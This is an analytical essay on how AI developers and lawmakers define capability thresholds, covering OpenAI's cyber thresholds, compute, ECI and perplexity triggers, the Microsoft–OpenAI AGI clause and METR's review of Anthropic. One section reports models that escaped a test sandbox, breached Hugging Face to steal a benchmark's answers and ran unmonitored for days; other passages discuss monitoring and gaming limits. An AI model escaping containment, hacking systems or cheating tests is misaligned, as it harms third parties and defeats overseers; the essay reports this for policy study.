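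Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total cost of $100 million. If a new model doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the total cost rises to $300 million. OpenAI's assessors would mainly need to know whether the model can automate the attacks. Google's would have to estimate the extra $200 million and then decide whether that is severe. Outsiders could check OpenAI's answer far more easily than Google's.

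Stelling and colleagues criticised words such as "severe" when they graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because most thresholds lacked measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall and 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk.

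These scores reflect more than exactness. The graders took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, and gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. They also graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic replaced its framework, which had scored highest, about two months later.

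### Treated as High

The first models OpenAI assessed under version 2, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High for any of the three abilities. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, and then to the GPT-5 models, without definitive evidence that they met the definition. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a general practice, stating that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

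The same thing happened with cybersecurity a few months later. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" but below High. The next month, it warned that its coming models would probably reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 5 February 2026, it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex with its High cyber safeguards.

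OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI found that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. It chose a test and a pass mark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary for High but not sufficient, partly because its simulated network had no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack.

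OpenAI used exact proxy tests for a loosely worded threshold, and it let them trigger the safeguards without claiming that they proved the ability. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for that skill, it scored 87 percent and the new model scored 90 percent. With 34 challenges and three tries at each, the difference is only about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI also weighed other evidence, so this benchmark may not have been decisive.

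OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model "hits" High, although the company had written that it lacked "definitive evidence" of dangerous ability (Fortune, 2026).

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group considered this a breach of Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

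The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The framework's table of thresholds lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" among the safeguards for High cyber ability, with no further condition. But the table's description of the risk mentions such behaviour only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the safeguards were required only if a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intention in the report released with the model.

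Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a careful post from April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer, treats it as slightly ambiguous. It lists the misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High cyber ability, but qualifies this with "probably". OpenAI's reading is therefore possible, though the column's heading, which refers to safeguards, favours the Midas Project's.

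OpenAI's treatment of the evidence is harder to defend than its reading of the table. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached High. For long-range autonomy, it relied on the model's failure to show the ability in proxy tests, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier and weaker model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. If OpenAI had used the same burden of proof for both abilities, it might have had to apply the safeguards under either reading of the table.

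A second condition in a definition also makes assessors more likely to miss a model that meets it. If they recognise each of two abilities 80 percent of the time when it is present, and their errors are independent, they will recognise both in only 64 percent of the models that have both.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty had become public when the dispute resurfaced in July. The case still shows how exact wording can narrow a disagreement. Both sides agreed that the High cyber safeguards applied, and they could identify the phrase on which the rest of the dispute depended. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified that phrase before the release. OpenAI explained it in a document published with the model, and so interpreted its own rule when it needed the answer.

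In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It reuses the High and Critical definitions for cyberattacks and biology almost word for word. The earlier framework listed safeguards for each threshold, but in this one OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations." Nothing shows that the dispute caused this change, though a company has a reason to make fewer exact promises in a document when it can be fined for breaking them.

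### A model with no threshold to cross

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and again applied its High cyber safeguards. The same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack range. Yet Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattack abilities. In version 2.2, Anthropic had written that such abilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0, less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues note that it did so without settling the question.

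Anthropic withheld the model from general release anyway. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. This was stricter than OpenAI's response, although only OpenAI had a definition.

People who favor judgment over fixed thresholds can fairly cite Anthropic's decision to restrict the model as a success, since its leaders saw what the model could do and acted although no policy required it. A threshold can also make a company less cautious if its staff treat the listed safeguards as permission to release. But outsiders could not have predicted Anthropic's decision from its policy, and Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking a promise. It would be just as free to release the next model to everyone if a competitor were about to launch something similar. OpenAI's customers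 and critics, by contrast, knew in December that High safeguards were coming and roughly what they would involve.

### "Of all severity levels"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities.

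Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, asked outside experts whether this met the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading it did. He also thought OpenAI could deny it, because the definition requires the ability to find flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have shown they could find the most serious kind, which give an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold.

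Taken literally, the word "all" would keep a model below the line if it missed a single type of flaw, even though the word looks exact. The other route to Critical, which has no such condition, covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets by a model given only a general goal. That is close to what happened, although people could dispute how hardened the targets were or how new the strategy was.

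Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that its model lacked long-range autonomy. But the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Whichever reading of the framework was correct, capability thresholds are supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

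### The first Critical model

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a different model, Astra. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

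OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account, using previously unknown flaws. These results are alarming, but they don't show that Astra can exploit flaws of all severity levels in "many" critical systems. OpenAI reached its verdict from the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows. Judgment made the threshold easier to meet in this case, since a strict reader of the definition could have asked for more proof.

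The consequence was milder than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI had promised to stop development until it specified adequate safeguards, but in 2025 it had not yet written any for the Critical level. It wrote them during August, while some work on Astra continued under the new controls. It then declared in a single announcement that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. One of its reasons was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what rate would have been too low. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), two days after the declaration and 27 days after the first warning.

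In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But when Astra met the 2025 definition, OpenAI was still applying it and had only announced that a revision would come.

The threshold still affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed an important product and paid for much stronger security, partly because a document written before Astra existed required it to. If OpenAI had also specified the safeguards for Critical models in 2025, outsiders could have judged whether Astra's safeguards met that standard.

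OpenAI also adopted a simpler trigger that August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Staff can apply this trigger by comparing a new model with one they already have, without deciding how many hardened systems the new model could break into. OpenAI would still have to say which tests settle the comparison, but if it monitors a harmless model by mistake, it loses only some computing power.

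## Could a single number serve as the trigger for every developer?

A company can reinterpret or rewrite a threshold that only it uses, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A number that applied to every developer would make this harder and would let outsiders compare companies. Legislators have already adopted one such number, the computing power used to train a model. In 2026, researchers proposed another, based on how fast benchmark scores rise, and OpenAI suggested a third, based on how well a model predicts text.

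### Counting operations

Legislators measure training compute in arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. It would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. Four well-known legal measures set their main threshold at one of these two figures.

| Measure | Line | Status in December 2026 |
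|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI (October 2023) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| The European Union's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |

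The main attraction of using training compute is that it is known early, since a developer plans its computing budget before training starts, when there is no model to test. Counting operations requires no expertise in weapons, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Lawmakers also had no agreed tests of dangerous abilities to use instead.

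They knew it was a rough proxy. Biden's order used its figures only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which has the same threshold but milder duties. The law comes close to adopting a deliberately falsifiable definition, with duties mild enough to make its errors tolerable.

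### What slips under the line

The clearest failure of a single compute threshold came to light on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

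Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported Senate Bill 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. If so, the recommendation is more credible than one that would burden only competitors.

A lower threshold would also go out of date, because better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI describes. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 25 months, so cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about two years of progress. If efficiency improved 27-fold a year, as Anthropic's example of doubled progress would require, the same cut would make up for only eight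 months.

Training compute also leaves out the computing done when people use a model. A reasoning model can get a better answer by working on a problem for much longer, but the extra operations do not count as training. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's training compute will not include most of the computing that produced the large one's knowledge. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

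Outsiders have misjudged compute use even though the count is exact. McCandlish said people had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed. Developers usually keep this figure secret, so readers of public documents could not have corrected the mistake, although a regulator with access to company records could have.

His disclosure is also a problem for plans to control AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include reinforcement learning, and that some proposals for international agreements assume dangerous models will need more computing power than anyone could hide. A commenter replied that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

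### Two ways to repair a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act treats its compute threshold as a presumption. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission, but it may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. A developer that used a lot of compute on a mediocre model can therefore contest a false alarm. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities, considering evidence such as benchmark scores and the number of users.

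The Commission can also change the number itself by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object. This is much quicker than passing a new law, but it would still take a good part of the eight months in the faster scenario.

Beginning by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. This is better than the arrangement Congress made for bank capital ratios because the review has a date, but in both cases nobody has to act on the findings. California's arrangement also does less to address individual mistakes. The law still covers a developer that has trained one model above the line, but duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing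 a report on it, do not apply to models below the line.

### Five times faster for three months

A measure of results would not go out of date as training became cheaper. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to set a common threshold for automated AI research. A developer would cross that threshold if its models improved at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

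The proposal combines the thresholds of three companies. Anthropic's policy referred to doubled progress, which would produce two years' worth in one year, or 12 extra months. OpenAI's referred to a fivefold pace for several months. Three months at that pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress, also 12 extra months. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because producing the same gain in less time would require more advanced AI, so every company has implicitly accepted that threshold. Google DeepMind's wording, that progress must be "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit either.

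To apply the rule, an assessor divides a developer's gain in ECI points by the time between two of its leading models, then divides the result by the baseline rate. If the developer releases models less than three months apart, the assessor compares the newest with an earlier model.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored about 161. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only 61 days earlier, so the comparison is with Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos Preview and scored 145.

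- Recent rate: (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year
- Baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet: (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year
- Ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.66

Anthropic had more than doubled its earlier pace on this measure but was well short of the fivefold threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that threshold. Using Opus 4.6 for comparison, despite the short interval, raises the ratio only to 3.29.

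Anterola and colleagues extracted the scores from a published document, so the scores are slightly imprecise. If each score is off by up to one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.07 to 3.43, which is still between a doubling and a fivefold increase.

The choice of baseline matters much more. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own version of the index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The baseline used for Mythos Preview falls almost entirely after that change. If Anthropic's earlier progress had been slower by the same proportion, a baseline from before April 2024 would be about 8.6 points a year, and the ratio would be about 5.1. Anterola and colleagues allow a baseline covering either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, so the answer could depend on which period is used. They do require a fixed period. If the baseline kept moving forward, a steady acceleration would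 keep raising it, and the trigger might never be reached.

If each company has its own baseline, the same rate of improvement can also put one company over the threshold and not another. A company that used to gain eight points a year would cross the fivefold threshold by improving as fast as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, even if it were only catching up by copying competitors. An industry-wide baseline, which Anterola and colleagues mention as an alternative, would avoid this.

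The ratio of 2.66 does not show its cause, which could have been a larger training run, a clever idea from a human researcher or an AI research assistant. METR needed extensive access to Anthropic to investigate the cause of the company's later acceleration, and much of the redacted evidence still had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for sudden changes in training compute and in benchmarks of AI research. They also argue that the cause may not matter much, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other danger.

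Their rule is also a lagging indicator. If Mythos Preview sped up research, the effect would appear only in the scores of its successors.

A company could lower the measured ratio by waiting longer to release a model. Suppose a model is ready 134 days after its predecessor, with a score exactly high enough to trigger the rule. If the company waits another 30 days to release it, the ratio falls from 5 to about 4.1. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but outsiders would need an audit to establish that date.

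Finally, a company that permanently doubled its pace would never trigger the fivefold rule, even though it would make ten years of normal progress in its first five years. The rule is acceptable to every company partly because it requires so little of them.

### How well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure called perplexity, which is lower when a model makes better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should compare how well their models do this.

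Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, the model uses the words so far to assign a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it assigns 1/8 to "really", 1/2 to "like" and 1/4 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, about 1.39, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

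Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pachocki published results for OpenAI's models on a hidden sample of the company's own code. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

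On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea of shared limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. This is an if-then commitment triggered by a general measure of ability instead of a specific danger.

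Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if compute stays the same. It also registered a sharp change in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

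The earlier part of the graph gives less support for using perplexity as a trigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through the training that follows pretraining (the initial stage, when a model learns to predict text). A perplexity limit would have missed almost all of that improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of hidden data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

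No one knows which abilities appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted where on the scale any capability would fall. A limit of 0.70 would be exact, but choosing it over 0.75 would rest on little more than extrapolation.

### Why comparing companies is difficult

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes a model's average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60. If the first model splits the passage into 60 tokens and the second splits it into 80, their averages are 1.0 and 0.75. A trigger set at any loss below 0.8 would stop only the second model, although the two are equally capable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

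Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach an unadjusted limit first. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and the adjustment was easy. They are probably right about the arithmetic, but companies would also have to agree on which text to test on. A sample of OpenAI's code may resemble OpenAI's training data more closely than its competitors' training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could create a shared set of test data fairly easily.

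### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and developers can alter the number. A limit on loss could also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

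His best evidence combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points, more than Anthropic's models gained in the baseline period used for the fivefold rule. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

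Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most. A model with a very low loss is likely to be capable, so loss can help show that an ability may be present. But the models a limit permits must also be safe enough, and a high loss cannot show that they are.

Changing the training data mix or the test format can also move the score, according to oaoage. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so one such word in the test makes its perplexity infinite. A subtler version could be just as effective. If 1 percent of the test tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million, its log-perplexity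 rises by about 0.13. At 2026's pace of progress, that would make the model look about ten months less advanced.

A limit is easier to game than a contest because a developer only has to make its model look worse. Auditors could look for suspicious training data or briefly train the model further to recover hidden predictions. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch crude attempts but might not be able to say what counts as gaming if a company changed its model's tokens or trained it for a different goal. Davidmanheim still considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score.

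### Saving progress for later

Under a limit on finished models, researchers can still find better methods. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If a competitor stole this progress or the limit ended, developers could quickly make much of the advance they had given up. They note that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. A cap on research compute, for instance, leaves spare chips that a company could later start using again.

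They support a perplexity limit anyway because they consider it better than nothing and hope developers would amend it as its faults appeared, which is the same argument supporters make for any deliberately falsifiable definition. They would like it much more if it also restricted research into better algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, was less supportive and would rather cap computing power directly or require a delay before companies use their new models.

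Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capabilities but had not named a concrete alternative, and Kaplan named one four days later. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants to combine a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI, with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Lorica (2026) reached a similar view on 6 December in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. He thinks the share of development work done by AI and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

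### Choosing among the three numbers

| | Training compute | Fivefold ECI rule | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a checker needs | Records of chips and running time, usually secret | Benchmark scores and release dates, which are public only for released models | The model as it was after pretraining, with shared test data and a common unit |
| When the answer arrives | Before or during training | At least three months into a speed-up | During or soon after pretraining |
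| Easy ways to stay below it | Use more compute at run time, or distil a larger model | Delay a release | Worsen predictions on the test, or rely on reinforcement learning |
| What a correction takes | New legislation in California, or a delegated act in the European Union | A new baseline or multiple that companies accept | A new limit, and possibly new tests of old models |

Compute is the best of these numbers for deciding early which developers a regulator should examine, but it is a poor guide to which of their models are dangerous, and it became a worse one in 2026. The ECI rule tracks ability more closely but triggers too late to give much notice. Perplexity can warn a developer before the later stages of training, while there is still time to prepare, but a reassuring score is little evidence that the model is safe.

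If every developer used the same number as its trigger, that number would be harder to correct. Competitors would have to agree on each correction, and the company most affected by it would have a reason to resist.

The measures fail on different models, which is a reason to use several and examine a model more closely if any one of them reaches its threshold. The ECI would reflect o3's abilities, which perplexity missed. Perplexity could reflect better algorithms even in a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Their errors are therefore likely to be more independent than those of one test repeated three times. However, using several measures would produce more false alarms, so the first response would have to require little effort.

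A developer could train modest models, improve them mainly through reinforcement learning, and double its normal pace year after year without setting off any of the three triggers. A limit on the ECI score itself would eventually apply to that developer, however it made its progress. Kaplan's proposal includes such a limit, but he has not yet said how high it should be.

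## Who should decide that a trigger has been met, or that its definition has failed?

A company with a voluntary safety policy writes the threshold, tests its models, judges the results and amends the text itself. With a speed limit, these jobs are divided. A legislature sets the limit, drivers try to keep to it, and a court decides whether a particular driver did. Only the legislature can change the limit.

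At Anthropic, the same official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. Staff can also report breaches to this officer, but they must have the option of reporting to at least one other executive. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

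This arrangement weakens standards and rules in different ways. In Kaplow's account, a judge decides what "reasonable care" means. If drivers judged their own cases, it would mean whatever each driver wanted. A speed limit needs less interpretation, but it would be no use if drivers could change it as they approached. A company can therefore make a trigger that depends on judgment more credible by giving up some of its power to judge whether the trigger has been met. If the trigger has an exact definition, the company can make it more credible by giving up some of its power to amend that definition.

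A company can't sensibly make an exact definition permanent if it expects the definition to fail, so someone has to be able to declare the failure. The company is a poor choice for this, as it is for deciding whether a trigger has been met. When a model meets an inconvenient threshold, the company can escape its commitment by finding fault with either the test or the definition.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI definition of AGI

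Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same problem in a commercial contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) follows the changes to this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

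The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is a judgment trigger, and a very loose one for a contract worth billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The trigger was the *ability* to generate the profits, so despite the exact figure, someone might have had to forecast them before OpenAI earned anything like that much. Profit was also a bad measure of intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from excellent but narrow products, or build an AGI and make little money from it. General intelligence was only part of what the two parties cared about, and the figure makes more sense as a way to protect investors, who would not lose their rights until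 OpenAI could pay them in full.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and no longer depend on AGI. The contract also contained a more exact trigger. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models.

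The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. This limit suited the contract because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft needed protection from a false alarm. An AI developer under a safety policy is more likely to make no declaration. In the earlier example with 100 models, the exact definition missed 6 dangerous models and gave 16 false alarms, for a loss of 76. A perfect panel that reviewed only the 30 positive results would remove the false alarms and reduce the loss to 60. If it reviewed only the 70 negative results, it would remove the misses and reduce the loss to 16.

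OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been met had not changed, then abandoned both two months later. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but not an exclusive one. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. OpenAI (2026) said the change would provide certainty and "greater predictability".

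Two companies with opposing interests and good lawyers thus tried a phrase, a sum of money and a panel before settling on dates. Dates work for a licence because both sides can put a price on a longer or shorter term. They would be a poor main trigger for weapons safeguards, since nobody knows when the relevant ability will arrive. But neither company could change the contract alone, an advantage that voluntary safety policies lack.

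### Anthropic's outside reviewers

METR is the nearest thing to an independent judge of Anthropic's thresholds. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Because the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

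METR had already shown it was willing to disagree with Anthropic publicly when it criticised the company's first Risk Report. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review alongside its original one, with an appendix on the differences. It promised another review if the final text differed from those plans in ways that affected its opinion. Readers could therefore see both the objection and the correction, which company policies rarely allow.

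A court's ruling guides later conduct because the judge gives reasons, but METR can give only some of its reasons. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the November assessment. METR could disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence, but that doesn't help readers predict how METR would apply "double the rate of progress" to the next model.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived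 with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

Anthropic's policy answers part of the complaint about independence by barring reviewers and their managers, in a formal outside review of a Risk Report, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or family, romantic or housemate ties to anyone there. It still allows friendships and shared offices. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish its findings and needs Anthropic's invitation to stay, whereas bank supervisors can close a bank.

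METR has been open about this dependence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Each could also leave quietly under a "silent exit option", so readers can't tell whether the companies that stayed are typical. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's work on OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but lists its work on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. METR didn't need permission to test DeepSeek and Qwen because anyone can download their weights.

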